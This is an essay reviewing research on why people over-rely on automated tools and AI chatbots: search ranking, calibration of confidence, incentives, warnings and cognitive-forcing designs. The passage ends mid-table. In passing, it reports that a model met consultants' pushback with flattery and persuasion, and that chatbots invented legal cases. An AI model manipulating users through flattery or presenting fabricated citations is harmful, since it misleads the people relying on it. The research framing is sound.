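Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied how that expectation changes with experience. Students viewed slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered their automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation made students trust the aid and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

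That last result casts doubt on the idea that explaining how a tool works will cure over-reliance. If the students learn that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier, they have a reason to forgive its errors but may be no better at spotting them.

A related mistake is to assume that any machine is more objective than a person because it has no moods, favourites or bad days. This is true of a calculator, but AI models can inherit biases from people and from data, as Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Healthy skepticism in AI*. They also mention that some of their relatives believe an AI model could refuse to make a wrong prediction.

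It isn't clear how common the belief in objectivity is. In Skitka's follow-up studies, students showed no preference for a computer over a set of gauges. People also disagree about whether a tool's lack of feelings is an advantage. In a 2026 study of AI summaries in web search, one participant trusted them less because each was "a soulless summary".

### Trust in the first search result

Search engines may have taught people to expect the best answer at the top. In an experiment reported in *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues secretly rearranged Google's results. One group of students saw the normal order, another the top two results swapped, and a third the whole page in reverse. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant to the question.

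*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), by an overlapping team, reports click counts for the same three orders. Outside judges decided which results looked more promising from their descriptions. This table combines pages in the normal order with pages whose top two results were swapped.

| Judges preferred | Clicked only the first link | Clicked only the second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
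|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first link | 34 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| The second link | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 | 0 | 55 |

The students responded to relevance. They chose the second link alone nine times when it looked better, but almost never when the first looked better. Position still mattered, since they chose the first link 15 times even though it looked worse. None of them suspected that anyone had changed the order.

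Limited attention doesn't explain this well. In an earlier phase of the study, students looked at the first two descriptions about equally often but clicked the first far more. Glick and Seabright also found that rank affects clicks partly by directing people's attention, but mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation in place of each website's. That reputation can also affect how relevant the results seem. When Jansen, Zhang and Schultz showed people identical results under four search engine brands, average relevance ratings differed by 25% between the best-rated and worst-rated brands.

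Trusting the order may have been reasonable, because a student sees only two lines about each page, while Google's ranking can draw on the whole page and on how other sites link to it. A first result that looks slightly worse may still be the better choice. The researchers removed that advantage without telling anyone, so the experiment shows that students relied on the ranking, but not that they were wrong to do so.

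Students also adjusted when the ranking got worse. When the results were in reverse order, they looked at more of them, and the average position of the links they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. Pan and colleagues found that, despite this extra scrutiny, these students were less successful than those who saw the normal order.

In April 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). A result's position still influenced where the students looked, but relevance now influenced their clicks much more than position did. When the researchers reversed the order of the results, about half of the clicks went to the bottom one, which Google had ranked first.

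People may have become better at searching, but many of these students were studying library and information management, so they were not typical searchers. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but it could have exaggerated the role of relevance, because choosing a link may lead people to rate it as relevant.

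People seem to lean on the ranking most when they can't recognise the right answer. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) suggests this about searches for a fact, in which users tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant. Someone looking for a particular homepage can usually tell from the result that she has found it. Questions to a chatbot are often more like searches for a fact, because the person asking doesn't know the answer.

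Search engines now often put an AI summary above the links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, showed 36 people ten simulated Google pages with such summaries. On average, participants spent 27 seconds per page looking at the summary and 15 seconds on the ten ordinary results, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. Yet of the 33 who compared the two in writing, 15 called the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 chose the summary, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference.

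People can therefore give most of their attention to a source they don't trust more than the others. Eight participants mentioned needing to check the summaries, and some said they had used the ordinary results to do so. Checking was harder than usual in one respect, because the researchers had removed the reference links that Google normally includes in its summaries.

### What a vague request leaves open

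Suppose a shop manager gives a chatbot her sales records and asks for her average monthly sales. Sales totalled £240,000 over the previous five months and £24,000 so far in the current month, which is half over. The average is £44,000 if the chatbot counts the current month and £48,000 if it doesn't.

The chatbot replies "£44,000". Her request left a choice open, and the model made that choice without mentioning it. The answer looks like a calculator's, so she has no reason to think it contains a guess. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the guess, because the arithmetic is right. She needs to refine the request, but first she has to notice that it left a choice open.

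Most requests leave several choices open. If the manager asks for a report on her sales, the model has to decide how long to make it, who will read it, which products to include and what to compare them with. If each of these four choices independently has an 80% chance of being what she would have wanted, the chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With a better model that gets each choice right 95% of the time, the chance rises to about 81%.

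Better models should therefore make vague requests less of a problem, but they can't use information the manager hasn't given them. The average she needs to plan next month's staffing may differ from the one her bank has asked for. A human accountant would probably ask what the average was for. She might get the same question from some AI systems, but an answer alone gives her no hint that the purpose matters.

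*How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, describes writing good requests as a skill that can challenge even experienced users. It reports that adding detail, setting constraints and refining over several rounds can greatly improve the output. It also says that the same request can get different replies on different attempts. This makes the skill harder to learn, because a user who rewords a request and gets a better answer can't tell whether the new wording caused the improvement.

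Research found that people without AI expertise had similar difficulties with earlier models. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues as evidence that they, and people who write prompts opportunistically, were largely inefficient at getting models to do their tasks. The 2024 paper argues that using ordinary language "gives the illusion of widespread accessibility".

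Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues traced part of the trouble to expectations people had formed by instructing other people. A manager who asks her deputy for the average can leave out the details because he knows the shop. If she leaves them out with a chatbot, she may be treating it too much like a colleague, which complicates the comparison with calculators and search engines.

In the 2024 software study, one of the 16 participants typed in keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Two described the task as a series of steps and got the help they wanted. The researchers had supplied guidelines for writing prompts, but participants called them "not necessary" because they found it faster to keep rewording their own requests. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* compares this to the "active user paradox", in which people start using a tool straight away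 even though reading the instructions first would save them time overall.

These participants did refine their requests, so they can't all have expected one request to be enough. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found that some users know an answer is poor but don't know how to improve it. Those users lack a skill rather than a correct expectation. The fourth view applies better to the shop manager, who doesn't know that anything is missing. None of these studies tested that case directly. Researchers could test it by showing some users a list of the choices the model had made for them and checking whether they revised more than others.

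### Judging an answer by its explanation

If people expect a tool to be right, they may also misread the signs that it might be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct. Chatbots don't normally show users this probability.

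Each of the 301 participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The researchers looked at two differences between people and models.

The calibration gap concerns how well confidence matches accuracy. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 50 answers and 60% confident in each of another 50, and 30 answers in each group are right. Her confidence is 30 percentage points too high for the first group and exactly right for the second, so her average error is 15 points. In the experiments, this error was much larger for people than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

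The discrimination gap concerns whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. In the example, the person's confidence doesn't separate them at all, because it was 90% for half of her right answers and half of her wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the models, it did about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on short-answer questions. For people who had read the models' normal explanations, it did only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

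Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants trusted the long ones more than the short ones, and the short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

The second view could explain this too, since a long explanation may make a question feel settled. But the researchers had asked participants to judge whether each answer was right, so the participants were presumably thinking about it. They seem to have treated length as a sign of knowledge, which fits the fourth view better. Length is a fair sign of knowledge in a student's exam answer, because a student who doesn't know the subject soon runs out of things to write, but a language model can produce a long answer even when that answer is wrong.

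The size of the calibration gap is less convincing. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is nearly always right would have overestimated the models here even if her usual trust was well placed. This problem doesn't affect the result on discrimination, because knowing the overall accuracy wouldn't tell her which answers were wrong.

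Being more suspicious wouldn't have helped these participants much either. On the multiple-choice questions, they could give their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They tended to doubt the model on questions where it was less accurate than average, but they didn't know enough to do better.

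People did understand plain statements of doubt. They were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This supports the prediction that people will judge a tool better if they have better information about it, although the researchers didn't test the matched wording on new users.

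### Advisers with an organisation's name on them

People may expect even more from a chatbot on the website of their bank, hospital or airline. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies that bear on how people use such advisers. It separates being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it, because a person can do any of these without the others. Only two of the studies examined scepticism, and six examined verification. Most recorded whether people relied on the answer, leaving readers to infer the earlier steps.

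One of the studies found that explanations made answers seem better, and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on incorrect answers. This suggests that an explanation can discourage people from refining an answer as well as from checking it. Blanchard and colleagues think an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Another study found that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people verify its errors and rely on it more appropriately. This seems to conflict with the camouflage experiment, where explaining why the aid made errors led to unwarranted trust. Perhaps people who know where a tool fails can tell which answers to check, whereas an explanation of the cause may only make the failures easier to excuse.

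It is still unclear whether an organisation's name makes people less careful. Blanchard and colleagues found little direct evidence, and the result on search engine brands is only loosely comparable. Such an effect would be understandable, because a customer can reasonably expect an airline's own chatbot to state its rules correctly. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer misleading information, though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. In the resulting case, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

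### Abandoning a machine after it fails

If people expected machines to be perfect, they would rely on them too much at first and too little after seeing a mistake. There is evidence of both. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it predicts better than a person, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

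The two findings are compatible if they differ in whether people had watched the algorithm fail. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that a machine works, in which case it errs 0.1% of the time. Otherwise it is faulty and errs 30% of the time. She is also 95% sure that her new assistant is competent, in which case he errs 10% of the time. Otherwise he is incompetent and errs 30% of the time. Then the machine and the assistant each make a mistake on the first task.

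| | Error rate she expects before the mistake | Error rate she expects after it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.6% | 28% |
| Assistant | 11% | 13% |

She now thinks there is a 94% chance that the machine is faulty, because a working machine would almost never make that mistake. She thinks there is only a 14% chance that the assistant is incompetent. If both actually err 10% of the time, she trusted the machine far too much before its mistake and trusts it far too little now, while her opinion of the assistant was about right throughout. A single expectation can therefore cause both over-reliance and under-reliance, even in someone who reasons carefully from her beliefs.

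This view can't fully explain why people accept automated output, though. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how often their flight aid was right and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

According to Marai and colleagues, later work by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This is also hard to explain by an expectation of perfection alone, since a slight change doesn't make the algorithm perfect. These people must have been willing to accept some errors, perhaps because they wanted some control over the result.

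People may also keep this expectation longer with chatbots than Dzindolet's students did with an aid they saw make errors. The shop manager, for example, may plan around £44,000 for a year without learning that the figure included half a month.

### Most users already know that AI makes mistakes

The survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues showed that hardly anyone believes AI is perfect. One objection to this view is that ignorance of the tool therefore seems a poor explanation for why many people still don't check its output.

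People can know that some of a chatbot's answers are wrong without suspecting the one on the screen. The objection therefore works only against a crude version of the view, in which people think a chatbot can't be wrong. Suppose the tenant believes that one answer in 20 is wrong and asks 20 questions. She can expect about one wrong answer, yet each answer is 95% likely to be right, so she can accept all 20 without contradicting herself. To accept only some of them, she would need a way to tell which were likely to be wrong. The participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were very poor at this.

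People who doubt AI in general may not doubt its particular answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Marai and colleagues report that a German court made a similar distinction in 2026, in a case about false statements in Google's AI summaries. The court rejected the defence that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, because nothing in the content had indicated that it was unreliable.

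Even so, the objection makes the fourth view a weaker explanation of why people don't check. Someone who knows that a tool makes mistakes, has the source beside her and still doesn't look has probably been put off by the effort or satisfied by the answer. The view is more convincing as an explanation of why people don't refine the output, because a person can know that AI makes mistakes without realising that her own request was incomplete. The shop manager, for example, could have checked every sum and still used the wrong average.

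## Do higher stakes, skill or warnings make people check?

The tenant might read her lease if a wrong date would cost her £2,000 rather than £50, if she had once worked for a letting agent, or if a line under the reply warned her that the chatbot makes mistakes. The four views lead to different predictions about each change, so experiments that raise the stakes, compare people of different skill or add a warning can help show where each view holds.

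### Paying people to be right

If people skip checks to save effort, they should follow a tool less readily as errors become more expensive. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. A person who weighs only rewards and effort accepts the tool's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Here P_AI is the chance that the tool is right, P_H is the chance that the person would be right alone, and λ is the effort of working alone. The reward for a right answer is γ, and the penalty for a wrong one is β.

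Suppose a worker is right 85% of the time on her own and the tool is right 80% of the time. She earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would pay a penny to avoid the work. Accepting the tool's answer is worthwhile for her if it is right at least 68% of the time, so she accepts it even though she is better at the task. If a right answer earned her 60 pence, the threshold would rise to about 83% and she would do the work herself.

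Rewards should have less effect if one of the other views is right. A reward can't increase how much a busy pilot can monitor at once, though it may shift her attention to whichever task pays. It may make people reconsider a ready answer, but only if they feel some doubt about it. Someone who wrongly believes that the tool is nearly always right will expect to earn the reward by following it.

Shaw and Nave tested rewards in the last of their three experiments, with 450 people and the same kind of puzzles as before. They paid 238 of them 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 got no bonus and no feedback.

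When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with money and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% vs. 87.6%), so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

The table shows how many puzzles people solved. The rows for the chatbot include puzzles on which they chose not to consult it.

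| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Money and feedback helped people most when they worked alone. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points in the group without money and feedback, and by 18.7 points in the group with them. In both groups, people missed a little under 30% of the puzzles they could otherwise have solved. So the group with money and feedback may have rejected more wrong answers largely because they knew the right answer more often, rather than because they judged the chatbot more critically. This estimate is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

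Shaw and Nave always gave money and feedback together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one mattered. Money gives people a reason to think, while feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. People who defer to an AI only because they think it's accurate should defer less once they see it fail, which is partly why Shaw and Nave included feedback. But each person had only seven puzzles, so someone who consulted the chatbot on half of them and found it wrong half the time would have seen it fail only once or twice.

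Some evidence covers stakes, skill and warnings separately. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent errors after seeing which of their solutions were wrong, with no change in pay. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only money in three of their experiments on film details. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. This table covers only people with access to the AI, and each cell gives the result without money first and then with it.

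| Experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Requests to the AI, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: payment rule explained once | 1%, 2% | 10%, 17% | 5.44, 4.93 |
| 3: reminder with every question | 2%, 8% | 11%, 16% | 5.27, 4.53 |
| 4: reminder, and AI answer shown automatically | 1%, 7% | 7%, 14% | none needed |

Having money at stake made people ask the AI less often and get more answers right. They still declined to answer far less often than people who had money at stake but no AI, who declined 21%, 41% and 39% of the questions in the three experiments. Money raised people's willingness to say "I don't know" by less than ten percentage points whether or not they had the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect, but they didn't find that it did.

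Under this payment rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, people with the AI and money at stake got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong. That works out to an average loss of 6.4 cents per question, compared with a loss of 1.3 cents for people without the AI.

Yet their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would gain 4.7 cents on average by answering, so answering made sense given what they believed. People this confident were probably not knowingly skipping a check to save effort. Their confidence fits better with people misjudging the tool, or with a ready answer removing their doubt.

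Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, so the extra correct answers could have come from checking, memory or better guesses. The payments were also small, and the task gave people little to reason from, so 10 cents wouldn't help someone who couldn't remember the colour of a football shirt. Trying harder at a maze usually does help, which may be why a larger bonus clearly reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

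What people earn the money for also matters. Holstein and colleagues compared three ways of paying 180 people who identified objects in distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

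The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results, while the flat bonus led people to sacrifice accuracy for the bonus. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right about an image and the person has a 60% chance. With the flat bonus, she earns an average of 2.7 pence by accepting the AI's answer and 3.6 pence by working alone, so she earns more by working alone even though she will be wrong more often. People respond to such payments, as the effort-saving view predicts, but paying them to check everything would be a mistake when the tool is better than they are.

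### Answering for mistakes

At work, people are more likely to have to explain a mistake than to pay a fine for it. If people weigh effort against loss, having to answer for mistakes should encourage checking much as the risk of losing money does. Accountability should also help if a ready answer tends to end people's thinking, because expecting to explain a decision gives them a reason to think it through first. It should do little for people who are sure the tool is right, since they expect to have nothing to explain. If people have too much to watch, accountability can only change what they neglect.

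According to Marcoccia and colleagues, a 2000 study of automated aids by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance and the errors people make by following wrong advice. It matters what people are accountable for. A call-centre worker judged on calls per hour is accountable too, but every check reduces that number.

Many workers don't have to answer for accuracy. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If this means that managers and customers didn't notice the errors, workers risked little by skipping the check, which fits the effort-saving view. It could also mean that the workers' own attention was elsewhere, which would support the attention view. The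 first reading seems more natural, and it suggests a simple remedy in which a manager checks a few items each week and discusses the results with staff.

That remedy can't be enough on its own, because lawyers still make errors even though judges and opponents look for them and courts can fine them. By mid-2026, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a research fellow at the business school HEC Paris, listed more than 1,400 cases from the previous three years in which courts had dealt with AI errors. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that courts were making about 350 to 400 such decisions a quarter. The number had seemed to be growing exponentially the previous autumn but had since levelled off.

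In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his filings cited an invented case. He promised that it would not happen again, and in the next sentence cited more cases that did not exist. He must have known that the tool invents cases, and he had strong reason not to cite them again.

A lawyer like this fails to check even though he knows the risk, knows how to look up a case and has a lot to lose. He may skip the check because the deadline is today, while any sanction is uncertain and months away. He may also feel that he has already done a search, because a citation with a case name, a court and a year looks like the result of one. Or he may know that the tool sometimes invents cases but not suspect this one.

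Time pressure probably makes people check less. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied people at hackathons, where teams build software in a day or two. It found that participants who preferred to review an AI's code in small pieces gave up the habit under pressure and accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. They had to build, debug, check and present their work in the same few hours.

The court cases don't show that sanctions have failed, however, because nobody knows how many people used AI and checked its output. If people filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents a quarter, 400 decisions would mean that one document in 250 led to a decision. The levelling off may mean that lawyers have become more careful, if their use of AI has kept growing. Or courts may have become less likely to write a decision about each error. The database also includes people who represent themselves, who have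 no law licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case.

High stakes can make people more willing to defer. Scientific American describes experiments by a team including Alan Wagner and Colin Holbrook, who first showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. Participants then classified images of people as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with each classification at random. Participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. Holbrook thinks participants "were really trying".

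Nobody was in real danger, so the study may not show how a drone operator would behave. But someone who fears killing a child has good reason to want a second opinion, and may give it more weight than she would in a quiz. The participants took the decision seriously, but they trusted a robot that was commenting at random. They wouldn't have learned this from higher stakes.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

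Skill can mean knowing the subject or knowing the tool. Someone who knows the subject is more likely to find an error and can find it faster, while someone who knows the tool has a better idea of how often it is wrong, and about what.

If people skip checks to save effort, those who know the subject should check more, because their checks are quicker and find more errors. If people mostly misjudge the tool, experience with it should help, as long as they see it fail. If the problem is limited attention, even experts should miss errors when they are busy. If ready answers replace thinking, expertise should help only those who use it before they accept the answer.

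*Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* notes that a plausible answer may depend on a condition that doesn't hold. Suppose a chatbot calculates a balcony's greatest bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, but uses the formula for a beam supported at both ends. For a load of w per metre and a length of L metres, that formula gives wL²/8. The correct value for a balcony fixed to the wall at one end is wL²/2, which is four times as much.

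A structural engineer would probably spot this at once. A person who knows a lot about chatbots but nothing about beams might repeat the calculation, get the same number and feel reassured. She would be better at checking a list of references, because she knows that chatbots invent them and can look each one up without understanding the field.

There is fairly good evidence that knowing the subject helps people catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers caught silent errors far more often than beginners, while frequent users of coding agents were not detectably better than others. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* reports that participants at the hackathons could not reliably judge AI output in areas they did not fully understand. Even those willing to check it wouldn't have known what to look for.

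But errors in automated output can mislead even experts. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got suggestions without errors.

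The trial shows that bad advice can still do harm when the people using the tool are physicians with 20 hours of training on it. It had no comparison group of untrained physicians or laypeople, so it doesn't show that medical knowledge or the training was useless. The physicians might have done even worse without the course.

An expert can also choose a poor way to check. Axios mentions a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a language model's output by challenging the model. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery. A consultant who doubts a market forecast would probably learn more by looking up last year's sales than by arguing with the model.

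Practice with an AI doesn't necessarily improve people's own judgement of the subject. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this with 67 people, who judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. Each person took part at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that presented evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

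With the chatbot, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average, but the improvement did not carry over to new items. In the last session, accuracy on the new items that followed the conversations was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. People got worse at spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

Rani and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run, but their results don't establish this because all 67 people used the chatbot and none judged headlines for four weeks without it. Some of the decline could come from boredom, tiredness or a harder set of items. When people judged items at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, the decline over four weeks was only 6.8 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the problem was temporary, though there was also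 no sign that people had learned anything lasting.

Participants in the study also had almost no chance to learn when the chatbot might be wrong, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items and removed the six it misjudged. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%. Deferring to the chatbot therefore worked very well here, and a month of doing so could easily leave someone less prepared for a chatbot that makes mistakes.

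People who use AI a lot may also like it more, which could make them worse at using it. Scientific American reports a study in which participants classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with positive attitudes towards AI did worse than people with less favourable ones. Attitudes made no such difference when participants believed the guidance came from humans. This is a reason not to treat enthusiasm for a tool as evidence of skill in using it, though it doesn't show that experience with AI makes people do worse.

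### Telling people that the tool makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to add, which may be why they are so common. They should work well if people don't check because they overestimate the tool. If people are saving effort, a warning should matter only when it makes an error seem likely enough to justify the check, so "summaries of papers are often wrong" should prompt more checking than "AI can make mistakes". If people don't check because their attention lapses, a warning should work briefly, then lose its effect as they get used to it. And if a ready answer stops people thinking, they may forget a warning they read beforehand by the time the answer appears.

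Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a general warning with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three patients from written descriptions that each fitted two possible diseases. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other disease was correct, and could change their diagnosis. Some students also saw a prominent notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

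Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The title's claim that such warnings fail is too strong, because these students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, which left little over-reliance for the notice to reduce. The result is also so imprecise that the notice could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. Both diseases fitted the description, so changing the diagnosis may not have been a mistake.

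A longer explanation was no more effective with students who relied on ChatGPT much more. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), final-year school students solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Some of the students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this.

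Researchers at Boston University tried more specific warnings, Scientific American reports. They told students either that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately or that it struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for a related task. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The mathematics warning had no significant effect, and few students checked their answers.

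Some of the students said they already trusted AI to do mathematics. This fits the idea that people expect a chatbot to work like a calculator, and one sentence may not be enough to change that expectation. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough".

The students who trusted the model's mathematics weren't necessarily careless. Language models have become much better at mathematics, and a student who had used one for homework all year might reasonably trust her own experience more than a warning. A specific warning is useful only while it is true, so somebody has to update it as the tool improves.

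*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a warning lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article's false claims did reduce its influence, and the warning and correction together removed it entirely. But someone has to find an error before correcting it, and users who accept output without checking don't look for errors.

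Some general warnings do have an effect. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), an online experiment with 208 Korean adults, people accepted less misinformation from AI if they had first read a warning that AI can make up plausible but false statements. Such warnings may work best just after people read them, and on people who haven't yet formed a view of the tool.

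A good warning should make people accept fewer false statements without making them reject many more true ones. Suppose a tool gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a warning makes a user reject an extra fifth of them without being able to tell which are wrong. She rejects two more wrong answers but also 18 more right ones, so she is probably worse off even though her over-reliance has fallen.

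In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people got advice from a language model on logic questions and on estimating numbers from pictures. The experiment tested three ways of reducing over-reliance, which Blanchard and colleagues list as a disclaimer, highlighting and an answer that was only implied. All three reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model, so they may have made people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. The models of 2024 made more mistakes than current ones, and with a more accurate tool, such caution would lead people to reject even more right answers for each wrong one.

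The wording of a warning affects how people feel about it. Kelley and colleagues asked survey respondents to mark the phrases in sample messages that they liked or found helpful, and the ones they didn't. About four people approved of "Verify the results" for every one who disapproved. For "AI can make mistakes", the ratio was only about 1.5 to one. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear instructions for checking.

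The advice is sensible, since most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, and an instruction at least tells them what to do. But their preference for "Verify the results" isn't evidence that it works, because the survey didn't test whether anyone who read it then verified anything. People might prefer it because it sounds helpful and is easy to ignore.

Some respondents asked how often AI is wrong, which kinds of answer are more reliable, and how to check results quickly, none of which either message covered. A message with this information for a particular task would be closer to the Boston warning about summaries, which did change people's behavior. A company could test such a message by showing it to half of its users and comparing how many in each half opened the sources.

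## Designs that make people think before they accept

A user can read the warning "AI can make mistakes" and accept the answer a second later. Cognitive forcing makes this harder by adding a step before she can accept, such as giving her own answer first. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* and tested three versions.

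### One task, three screens

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar. They used one menu to choose the ingredient to remove and another to choose its replacement. Each menu had about ten options. If the meal was salmon, rice and green beans, for example, they should have removed the rice.

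The ordinary version of the tool shows the AI's suggestion from the start. It lists the ingredients the AI recognised and four replacements, with the carbohydrates each would save and how similar it tastes. When the AI makes a mistake, it overlooks the rice and suggests replacing the beans. Anyone who compares the list with the photograph can see that the rice is missing from the list.

The three forcing versions use the same suggestion but delay it:

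- **Ask for it.** She sees the photograph, the menus and a button marked "See AI's suggestion". Nothing more appears unless she clicks.
- **Answer first.** She chooses from both menus without help. The suggestion then appears, and she can change her choice or keep it.
- **Wait for it.** The message "AI is processing the image" stays on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appears. The researchers hoped that she would form her own view in the meantime.

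### What the first experiment found

The results cover 199 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The simulated AI was wrong about three of every 12 meals. For comparison, some people had no AI, some had the ordinary version, and some had a version that also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The table combines the last two as "plain explanations".

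| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
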